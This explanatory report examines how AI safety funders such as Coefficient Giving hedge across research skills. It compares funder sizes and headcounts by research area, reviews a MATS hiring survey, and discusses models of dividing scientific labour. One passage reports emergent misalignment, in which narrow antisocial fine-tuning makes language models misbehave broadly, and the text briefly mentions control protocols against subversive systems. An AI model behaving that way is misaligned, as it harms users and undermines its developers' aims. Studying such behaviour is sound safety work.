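# How funders try to keep a variety of skills in AI safety research

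## What is a hedge on research skills, and who pays for AI safety research?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Some researchers build tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. Others examine how a trained model arrives at its answers (interpretability), design protocols that would keep a system harmless even if it tried to subvert them (AI control), or write mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified. These jobs require different training, since a good security engineer usually cannot prove theorems and few mathematicians have run a large experiment on a language model. Skill diversity means the range of methods and disciplines that a field's researchers can use competently, not their demographic background.

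Which skills look worth paying for depends partly on when funders expect transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when it will arrive. People call timelines "short" if they expect it within a few years and "long" if they expect it to take a decade or more. Training has a lead time, the gap between paying for it and having its results, so funders' timelines affect whether they expect those results soon enough to matter.

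Two funders who disagree only about when transformative AI will arrive may fund people with quite different training. Suppose a funder thinks it is equally likely to arrive in three years or in fifteen, and counts only the work that a person does before then. A five-year doctorate yields no work in the early case and ten years in the late one, for an average of five. A three-month course yields 2.75 or 14.75 years, for an average of 8.75. Funding the doctorate is then better only if a year of its graduate's work is more than 1.75 times as useful as a year of the course graduate's. If the chance of the early date is 80%, the required ratio rises to about 2.6. This calculation is crude because it ignores costs and the research that doctoral students do during their training.

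A funder unsure when transformative AI will arrive can hedge by spending on work that would be useful if the scenario it mainly plans for turns out wrong. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), openly hedges in how it assigns its staff. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which dates from after August 2026, one team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the other AI teams divide the field by theme and hedge across different dates. The head of this grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, but still thinks most of the work would be worth doing if timelines were long. Hedging across dates doesn't necessarily hedge across skills, because every one of those teams could end up paying for the same kind of researcher.

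### Money, methods and people

A funder can spread money across projects, methods, and people with different skills. Funding ten groups that all test models for hacking ability protects the funder if one group turns out to be badly run, but not if such tests prove to be the wrong tool. Funding projects that use different methods guards against that. But even those projects rely on people who already have the skills to do them, so there may be nobody able to take up a method whose importance becomes clear only later. Funding people with a variety of skills guards against this, and a lack of variety in skills takes longer to correct than a lack of variety in projects or methods.

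One of Coefficient Giving's recent grants shows how much faster money can be approved than researchers can be trained. In 2026 the funder approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving says approval came 12 days after the first conversation. A mathematics doctorate alone commonly takes about five years, with an undergraduate degree before it and often several years of junior posts after it. Universities and governments paid for most of this training, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving could act quickly because the skill already existed. If universities had trained only software engineers for the past twenty years, no grant made in 2026 would have filled an institute with mathematicians by the end of the decade.

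If neighbouring disciplines already train mathematicians, economists and security engineers, perhaps AI safety funders can borrow them when needed and leave the training to others. How well this works depends on the switching cost, which is the time and money needed to move a trained researcher to a different kind of work. A mathematician who will still be proving theorems, but about a new subject, may need little of either. Someone who has spent five years running experiments on language models and now has to learn to prove theorems presumably needs much more. And no outside discipline trains people in skills that only AI safety uses. Where switching costs are high and most of the field has prepared for one scenario, the result is skill lock-in, meaning that the field cannot change direction quickly because its people trained for something else.

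Funders can redirect money quickly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, describes how they closed a request for proposals (a public call for applications that lists the research a funder wants) to spend more time on strategy and on headhunting for gaps that applicants had not filled. Finding people has been harder. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff report that they and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. The staff mainly describe a shortage of founders and grantmakers, which is only indirect evidence about research skills. But it suggests that even a funder with a billion dollars to spend cannot always hire the kind of worker it wants in the year it wants them.

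### The funders and their sizes

By its own figures, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Other donors provide a small but growing share. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from them in 2025 across all its causes, from global health to farm animals.

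The most useful source on the other philanthropic funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder backed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M |
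| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Vehicle for the donor Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focused on academic research | $10M | $20M |
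| Manifund | Open platform where individuals make grants independently | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 | $0 | $4M |

Two smaller funds complete the list: the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, at about $10 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund, at about $3 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reported that the second was in a transitional period and warned that its money might come late. Resolution's single grant is twice what the last five funders in the table together expect to give in 2026. The list also has fewer independent sources of money than names. Moskovitz's money reaches both Lightcone Commons and Coefficient, and Coefficient supports BlueDot, so the bulletin counts some dollars twice.

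Based on the list's totals, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of philanthropic giving in 2025 and 56% in 2026, but both shares are uncertain. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because the two count different categories of grant. The bulletin's 2026 figure for Longview is double the amount moved by June. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. Without it, Coefficient's 2026 share rises to about 65%.

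Coefficient's own comparison with climate philanthropy gives a quite different figure. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropic spending on climate risk, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22–37%. This is hard to reconcile with the bulletin, which lists only about $550 million for 2025, a year in which Coefficient's own giving doubled. Either the bulletin misses many donors or the climate comparison defines the field more broadly. The often repeated figure of 60% appears in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, but that page puts Coefficient's 2024 AI safety spending at about $50 million, less than a third of the funder's own later total, partly because it counts only technical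 research. The 60% figure is too old to rely on, even if it is close to the 2026 estimate.

These shares cover only philanthropy, but governments and universities also fund research. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, supports outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Universities contribute salaries, doctoral stipends and laboratory space, but seldom label this support as AI safety, so it is hard to total. If governments and universities together spent a hypothetical $200 million in 2026, Coefficient's share of all spending outside the companies would fall from 56% to about 51%; at a hypothetical $500 million, it would be 44%. A reasonable estimate of its share in 2026 is therefore about half, though anything from 40% to 65% is plausible.

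AI companies employ many safety researchers and choose what they work on. Longterm Wiki puts the leading laboratories' combined safety budgets at over $500 million, but that figure needs checking. The companies also influence which skills students learn, since students train for the jobs they hope to get.

### Coefficient's case for having competitors

Coefficient Giving has argued that it should not be so dominant, and in October 2025 it gave new donors several reasons to enter the field. Good Ventures declines some opportunities that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy organisations need funders who suit their political setting. Many grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one dollar more. The staff also think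 the field as a whole has too little money for the size of the risk. They estimated that the grants they recommend to outside donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

Coefficient's business is advising donors, so it seems prudent to discount that multiple somewhat. Most of these reasons concern the donor's political identity or the total amount of money, and would hold even if every researcher in the field had the same training. Another reason does bear on skills. Coefficient and Good Ventures hold a "concentrated share" of the funding, and other funders can correct their "blind spots". The staff gave an example of their own shortcomings. They had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, using its own judgement, was already paying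 for some of that work while they caught up.

Still, a second funder adds variety only if it judges some research differently from the first. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from late 2024, gave most work on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is and what it means to reason well) as an example of research below Coefficient's funding bar at the time. New donors who applied the same bar would not fund that work either.

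### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large donors will probably come from the AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company has also committed 5% of its stock to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a new entity within the company according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Other employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts, at three to one for those with longer service. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates of about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion for employees' pledges and $53 billion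 for the match. The $156 billion total apparently excludes the co-founders' promise.

Those figures are not a budget for AI safety. The $80 billion assumes a share price of about $95, but the offer price was $83 and the shares fell below that within a week of the listing, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. It adds that the co-founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some gifts will go into donor-advised funds, where money can wait for years before a charity receives it. Global health, animal welfare and other causes will also compete for the money. The Public Benefit Fund's first announced commitment, $200 million, is for studying AI's effects on workers. Even so, 1% of TechCrunch's total would be about $1.6 billion, more than Coefficient is likely to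 spend on AI safety in 2026.

Less is known about donations from OpenAI's staff. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that the company let current and former employees donate vested equity in November 2025, after an 18-month delay, but did not give a total. These personal gifts are separate from the $250 million that the bulletin forecasts from the OpenAI Foundation.

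Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* raised the possibility, under the heading "group think", that this money would make the field's skills less varied. Many of the independent organisations that monitor AI companies employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and donors tend to fund what they already believe in. According to the article, groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or design workable rules for companies were likely to gain most. The money was unlikely to reach campaigners for a pause in AI development or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for theoretical work. Anthropic also has close personal ties to the field's existing funders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz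 was an early investor in the company. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

This forecast concerns donors who have mostly not given yet, and there are reasons to doubt it. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and thousands of people deciding separately might back stranger projects than one grantmaking staff would. KSL reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told an audience in July 2026 that he did not expect his organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But donors with demanding jobs have little time to study a research field, and advisers such as Coefficient and Longview exist to do that work for them. If most of the new donors take the same advice, they will add few independent judgements about which skills to fund.

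## How narrow are the field's skills now?

AI safety researchers study a wide range of problems but use a fairly narrow range of methods. Most of their published work consists of experiments on language models, and few of them work mainly on mathematics or theory, though the counts behind this conclusion are rough. The narrowness would matter less if researchers could move easily from one kind of work to another.

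### Research by area

The most detailed map of the field is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which Coefficient Giving funded. The reviewers collected over 3,000 links from paper archives, forums and the publications of about 120 safety researchers. They used a language model to discard irrelevant links, then sorted the rest by hand into 74 research agendas, spending about two hours on each agenda. The works date from the year ending in November 2025.

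The table below counts the works that the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists under each agenda. It leaves out the review's separate list of 54 works by AI companies because some of those works also appear under an agenda.

| Area | What the research does | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Shapes or monitors a model's behaviour, mostly without examining its internal workings | 222 | 29% |
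| White-box safety | Examines a model's internal workings | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | Tests models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | Develops mathematical and philosophical accounts of AI systems | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent research | Studies many AI systems, or AI systems within human institutions | 62 | 8% |
| "Make AI solve it" | Uses AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems | 25 | 3% |
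| Safety by construction | Designs systems that are safe because of how they are built | 13 | 2% |

One way to summarise such a table is the effective number of areas, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four areas have 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of a field's researchers, the squares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, and the effective number is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Four equal shares would give 4. The sum of squares is the chance that two researchers picked at random (possibly the same person twice) work in the same area. That chance is high when one area dominates, so the effective number is low even if the field also has many small areas.

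The seven areas in the table have an effective number of 4.5. The same formula gives 42 for the 74 agendas, so the answer depends heavily on how finely one divides the field. Neither number accounts for how similar the areas are. Someone who tests models for deception could probably learn to build a lie detector for them quickly, but the formula treats those two jobs as no more alike than either is to proving a theorem.

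For skill diversity, it makes more sense to group the works by method. Black-box safety, white-box safety, evaluations and "make AI solve it" all rely mainly on experiments with trained models, and together they make up 82% of the works. Counting them as a single area lowers the effective number to 1.5. This grouping is crude, because some work in these areas, such as some research on debate between AI systems, consists of proofs. But moving even a tenth of the experimental works into theory would raise the number only to 1.7. A more serious objection is that a security engineer who attacks a model and a researcher who maps its internal representations are both experimenters but share only some skills, so 1.5 is probably too low.

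The review also has gaps that affect these figures. According to its *Methodology* page, it omits policy and misuse, uses only public information, and mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Early theoretical work often takes years to become a paper, so the field may be less experimental than it appears in the table. The same work can appear under several agendas. A commenter whose work the review covers also reported that three of the titles listed in the review did not exist, although the links beside them were correct.

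### People by area

Papers are an imperfect guide to skills, since one person can write ten of them. A headcount of technical AI safety organisations from September 2025 is more direct but was done less carefully. Its compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. Excluding closed organisations and one duplicate entry, it counts about 610 people in 17 categories, and the effective number of categories is 5.1. A third of the people are in a "miscellaneous" category, which consists mostly of experimental work.

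Only 13 of the 610, or about 2%, were in categories for theory or provable safety. The count had included another ten theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose technical work is now listed as having ended in 2024. Those ten were more than half of everyone listed under agent foundations, so the field can nearly lose a rare skill when one organisation changes its plans.

The headcount's compiler put everyone at an organisation into one category. All 40 people listed at Anthropic, for instance, count as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company. The compiler also missed academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, as well as many Chinese groups. The headcount lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a researcher there estimated that it had 18.

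The headcount's biggest omission is probably people who work at AI companies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's training until it behaves better. Adding 500 people to the headcount's language-model category would cut the effective number from 5.1 to about 3.1. Whether they belong there is debatable, because much of this work also makes a commercial product more useful. But their jobs are a large part of the market that students prepare for.

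The field has become broader outside technical research. The same compiler estimates that the number of people working on AI safety policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while technical staff doubled from 300 to 600. The policy figure is probably too high. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

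All these counts predate Coefficient Giving's large grants of 2026, which could quickly change the field's mix of skills because it has so few theorists. If Tsimerman's institute employed 50 mathematicians, a hypothetical figure, theory's share of the headcount would rise from 2% to about 9%.

### What safety teams want to hire

The people who run training programmes help to decide which skills newcomers acquire. MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In early 2024 its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others about the people they needed. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues divided researchers into three types:

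- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments and choose what to test on the basis of their own theoretical models.
- Iterators are empiricists who run experiments quickly and use each result to decide on the next.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted iterators, followed by amplifiers. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put iterators first, while those with 10–30 staff needed amplifiers more, to manage people and projects. Academics mostly wanted iterators too, though they rated connectors more highly than the companies did. Small organisations had little use for connectors because most had formed around a founder who already was one. Funders of independent researchers said they would rather see proposals on a few established research directions than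 on many speculative new ones.

These types describe how people work, so a mathematician or an economist could be any of the three. But the companies were looking for iterators with a strong machine-learning background, and hiring them would add more of the skill that already dominates the field.

The interviews led MATS to favour iterators when selecting fellows, because it considered them comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. It also decided not to select against amplifiers, and to give connectors more time without judging them on short-term output. Yams and colleagues thought the field might already be attracting too many inexperienced connectors, and one interviewee complained that plenty of "idea guys" have ideas that are not very good.

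Some practitioners put more weight on amplifiers. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that managers were the team's most important hires. One of the report's authors answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a training programme still needs to produce many more iterators than managers. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd, who had managed and edited the report, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of building the field.

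MATS did another 23 interviews in late 2025. Technical teams still strongly preferred iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more routine experimental work. This forecast deserves caution because the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and nobody has formally checked how the earlier findings held up.

The later interviews also suggest why the field may stay narrow even when outsiders want to join. Teams have too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they prefer candidates a trusted colleague has already worked with. A candidate from an unusual discipline is less likely to have such a reference. Some outsiders do seem willing to try. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to enter the field.

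MATS has supported theory as well as experiments. By 2024 this included Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, John Wentworth's work on selection theorems, and research on cooperation between AI systems by Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld. Kidd invited more mentors in agent foundations, which he thought was particularly short of them. These examples show that the programme was open to theory, but they don't show how many of its fellows worked on it.

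### Should current demand guide training?

Interviewing employers works well for identifying existing jobs, but it is a poor way to find out which skills are missing, because hiring managers will not report vacancies for skills that no organisation uses. One reader of the MATS report compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

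In the discussion on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that people in the field were confusing what existing teams would like help with and what it would take to solve alignment. In his view, mainstream work suffers from the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Experiments on current models offer quick feedback, funding and colleagues, but these advantages are not evidence that the experiments address the hardest problems.

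Benson-Tilsen argued that even if people in the field know more about it than anyone else, the value of their combined judgement as a guide depends on how well they know how to turn effort into progress. His impression was that, a couple of years earlier, nearly all experts would have agreed that their own plans for alignment would not work. If he was right, their hiring preferences are weak evidence about what newcomers should learn.

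Another participant imagined a field with 10,000 interpretability researchers and ten people working on agent foundations. Interpretability would offer most of the jobs, funding and concrete project ideas, and most researchers would probably call it the most promising direction. An interview study would then recommend training more interpretability researchers, whether or not the original split was sensible.

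Kidd replied that the report described the jobs and funding available, not what ought to exist. Benson-Tilsen accepted that "talent needs" could mean this. Kidd also thought it would be wrong to mislead newcomers, who would find few mentors, jobs or grants for theoretical work, and he added a warning about this to the report. This is a good defence of the report as career advice, but a weaker defence of using it to choose fellows. MATS cannot create all the jobs its fellows will need, so it has some reason to follow demand. Funders have less reason to do so, because they can pay for the jobs as well as the training.

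### The case for concentration

The field may be concentrated on experiments because they work. They can show within weeks that an idea is wrong, while a theorist may spend years on a mistaken one. A defender of mainstream research argued against Benson-Tilsen that the most useful work tends to begin when someone tries something very simple and gets an unexpected result. On this view, researchers should try many things and get feedback quickly, because they can't easily predict which part of the problem will be hardest.

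There also seems to be plenty of experimental work left to do. According to one of the MATS report's authors, a typical request was for about 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and only one or two connectors. He inferred that each research agenda could absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and money. If so, another iterator would still be very useful, and the usual argument from diminishing returns is weak. But he also thought that a team of five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 iterators alone.

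However, a method's popularity is not very reliable evidence that it works. The largest interpretability agenda in Arb Research's review, with 44 works, is sparse coding, which tries to break a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, the agenda's main tool, and gave the research lower priority. This could be a warning against crowding into a fashionable method, but it also shows experimenters finding a weakness themselves and changing course without learning a new profession.

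Emergent misalignment is a better example of how far general machine-learning skills transfer. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Arb Research describes this as a new agenda and lists 17 works on it, including one from OpenAI. People who knew how to train and test language models could switch to this topic easily and almost at once.

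That example involves a new question but familiar methods. Moving into a different kind of work appears to take longer. Yams and colleagues reported that even iterators hired from outside AI safety can need six months or more of extra training, and that hiring connectors from outside is "nearly impossible". They also found that experienced iterators often do well in jobs designed for connectors. But connectors, as they define them, usually design and run experiments too, so this is little evidence that an experimenter could quickly become a mathematician.

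## Why might a field with varied skills do better?

Even if experiments on language models are the most promising way to make AI safe, it doesn't follow that every researcher should do them. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made this argument about science in general, with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so they all take X-ray photographs. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure. Each of them made a sensible choice, but nobody was trying the other method in case the X-ray photographs failed.

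Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, but calculations in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move them. A few geologists kept working on his theory anyway. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

### Two methods and 100 researchers

A hypothetical field with two methods illustrates when such a hedge helps. Method A has a 0.6 chance of being workable, and method B has an independent 0.3 chance. If a method is workable, n researchers using it have a 1 − e^(−n/30) chance of success. Thirty researchers would then have a 63% chance and sixty would have an 86% chance, so the second thirty help less than the first.

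If all 100 researchers use A, their chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−100/30)), or 0.58. If 70 use A and 30 use B, A succeeds with probability 0.54 and B with probability 0.19. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.19), or 0.63. Splitting helps because the hundredth researcher on A adds only 0.0007 to the chance of success, while the first researcher on B adds about 0.004.

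One more researcher would add the same amount to either method when A has 30 × ln(3.5), or about 38, more researchers than B. The 3.5 is the ratio of the methods' odds of being workable, which are 0.6/0.4 for A and 0.3/0.7 for B. A field of fewer than about 38 people therefore does best with everyone on A, while a larger one does best with the first 38 on A and the rest divided equally between the two methods.

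| Researchers | Best split between A and B | Chance of success | Chance with everyone on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 and 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 44 and 6 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 69 and 31 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 169 and 131 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Variety therefore helps very little until the favoured method is well staffed. How many people that takes depends on how quickly the method uses up its opportunities. If the 30 in the formula were 90, the threshold would rise from 38 people to 113. So it matters whether an AI safety agenda can absorb more than 100 experimenters, as one of the MATS report's authors guessed. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety.

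The result also depends on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that A and B could not both succeed. With the same numbers, that assumption lowers the threshold to 21 people, and the best split of 100 researchers gives a 0.74 chance of success. At the opposite extreme, if B is workable only when A is, everyone should use A however large the field becomes, because B offers no protection if A fails. A funder that wants a hedge should therefore ask what would make its favourite method fail, and whether that would also make the alternative fail. For example, two kinds of experiment on current language models may both mislead if later systems work very differently. A theorem about learning systems in general might still apply, though its assumptions could be false.

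In all these calculations, the first few people on a method are the most useful. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where a handful of researchers achieve almost nothing and progress speeds up only once enough people have joined. If either method could be fully staffed by fewer than half of the available researchers, the field should staff both. If one method could usefully occupy the whole workforce, everyone should join the more promising one. Between these extremes, splitting the workforce may or may not be better. For such methods, spreading a few people over many unusual approaches could be worse than having no variety.

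Researchers can spread out across methods without a planner if they have a reason to avoid crowded ones. Kitcher imagined selfish scientists competing for a prize that everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of getting. A scientist can then do better by choosing a less promising method because fewer people would compete for the prize if it succeeded. In the example, 100 such scientists would settle at about 78 on A and 22 on B, with a 0.62 chance of success, which is nearly as good as the best split. However, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models like this one behave quite differently. The mechanism also works only if scientists can afford to work on B while they wait for the prize. In a field where a few funders pay most of the salaries outside companies, a researcher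 may be unable to choose the less crowded method unless one of those funders likes it.

### Giving up on a good method too soon

Unlike the scientists in these examples, real researchers have to learn each method's chances of success by trying it, and a run of bad luck can put them off a good method. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of this problem, and Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later reran it under a wider range of conditions (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

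In the simplest version of his model, a group of researchers chooses between an old method that succeeds half the time and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. The new method is in fact better, succeeding 50.1% of the time, but each researcher starts with a random opinion about it. In every round, they pick the method they currently think is better and try it 1,000 times. They then update their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Trying the old method teaches them nothing, because they already know how often it succeeds. So if they all abandon the new method, they will never discover that it is better.

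Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. The ring was slower but reached the right answer more often. One misleading batch of results could convince everybody at once in the fully connected group, whereas in the ring it reached only a few people and others went on testing the new method. He concluded that a scientific community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members should disagree for long enough to test the alternatives properly, and then agree.

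The history of peptic ulcer research shows what can happen when a field lacks varied skills. Nineteenth-century researchers had proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, and some later doctors reported success with antibiotics. Most researchers dropped the idea after a 1954 study of biopsies from over 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, but the study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the hypothesis around 1980 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

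Zollman's case for limiting communication holds only under fairly narrow conditions. With ten researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring network's accuracy advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points when the new method's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when researchers collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 0.501, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring did so in every run, but the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

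These results are evidence against keeping researchers in ignorance, but not against diversity. Rosenstock and colleagues noted that the need for transient diversity held in all the models they discussed. They preferred to maintain that diversity by having some people keep investigating the less popular option, or by requiring more evidence before anyone drops it, because everyone can still see all the data. A funder can do something similar by paying a few researchers to keep using an unpopular method while reading the same papers as everyone else.

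Other work on group problem-solving also suggests that variety helps. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many arrangements known to improve a group's answers, such as sparse networks and people's reluctance to change their minds, help because they keep more solutions under consideration. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups did better when members copied any neighbour whose solution beat their own than when they always copied the best one, since copying the best could leave the whole group stuck on a mediocre answer. However, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that whatever preserves disagreement can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

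### Searching unknown territory

Researchers often have to find promising approaches for themselves, rather than choose between two known methods. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented this as a search across a map. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid stood for one approach to a topic, which combined a question, instruments, analysis and background theory. The square's height represented the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. Most of the map was flat, with two hills, and the scientists could see only what they or others had already explored.

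Each simulated scientist followed one of three rules. "Controls" ignored everyone else and tried to walk uphill. "Followers" preferred squares that others had visited, and "mavericks" avoided them. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, while ten followers never did, and even 200 followers did so only 12% of the time. All-maverick groups did far better than either. Weisberg and Muldoon also reported that a few mavericks helped followers discover more, and concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal for many research topics.

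In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) attribute much of this to programming errors. The program sent followers to a visited square if it was at least as important as their own, but it should have sent them only if the square was more important. On flat ground, followers therefore moved back and forth between two squares indefinitely. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill took 249 steps on average to find both peaks, compared with 6,075 for the original controls.

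Alexander and colleagues then corrected the followers' rule and tracked the followers and mavericks separately. A hundred followers on their own explored 23% of the important squares. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers explored 21%. The mixed group discovered more overall, but only because of the mavericks' own discoveries.

Other critics found different problems. Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, pointed out that even the original results implied that everyone should be a maverick, which doesn't support mixing the two types. In Thoma's own model, a division of labour helps once scientists can move beyond approaches close to their current one. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could make a large difference.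 Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the model and found that diversity helped only when the problems were hard enough, much as Rosenstock and colleagues found for communication.

It is therefore hard to draw a firm lesson from the landscape model. It does illustrate how badly a field can search if its members mostly copy one another. But its mavericks and followers differ in how they choose their next project, not in their skills. Weisberg and Muldoon mentioned that a more complex version could give each scientist a set of skills, but theirs did not.

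### What it costs to change direction

The theoretical case as a whole has the same gap between varied projects and varied skills. In the two-method example, all 100 researchers can use either A or B, so the argument supports a variety of projects, but it supports a variety of skills only where switching methods is hard. Kitcher acknowledged that the difficulty of retraining might make it harder to distribute scientists well, and *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) examines the practical obstacles to moving them from one method to another.

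The economist Kyle Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to change direction in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, regularly invites applications on topics it chooses. Myers compared those topics with what scientists had already published, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. From this, he estimated how much extra funding it takes to attract someone whose previous work is a little further from the topic.

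Myers found that even a small change of direction requires a substantial amount of money, and concluded that the switching costs of science are large. He studied moves between topics within biomedical research, where a scientist could probably keep many of the same techniques. Moving to another discipline should cost more, although he did not study that. His estimate reflects what scientists demand in exchange for moving, which depends on their preferences and their doubts about winning the grant as well as the time needed to learn something new.

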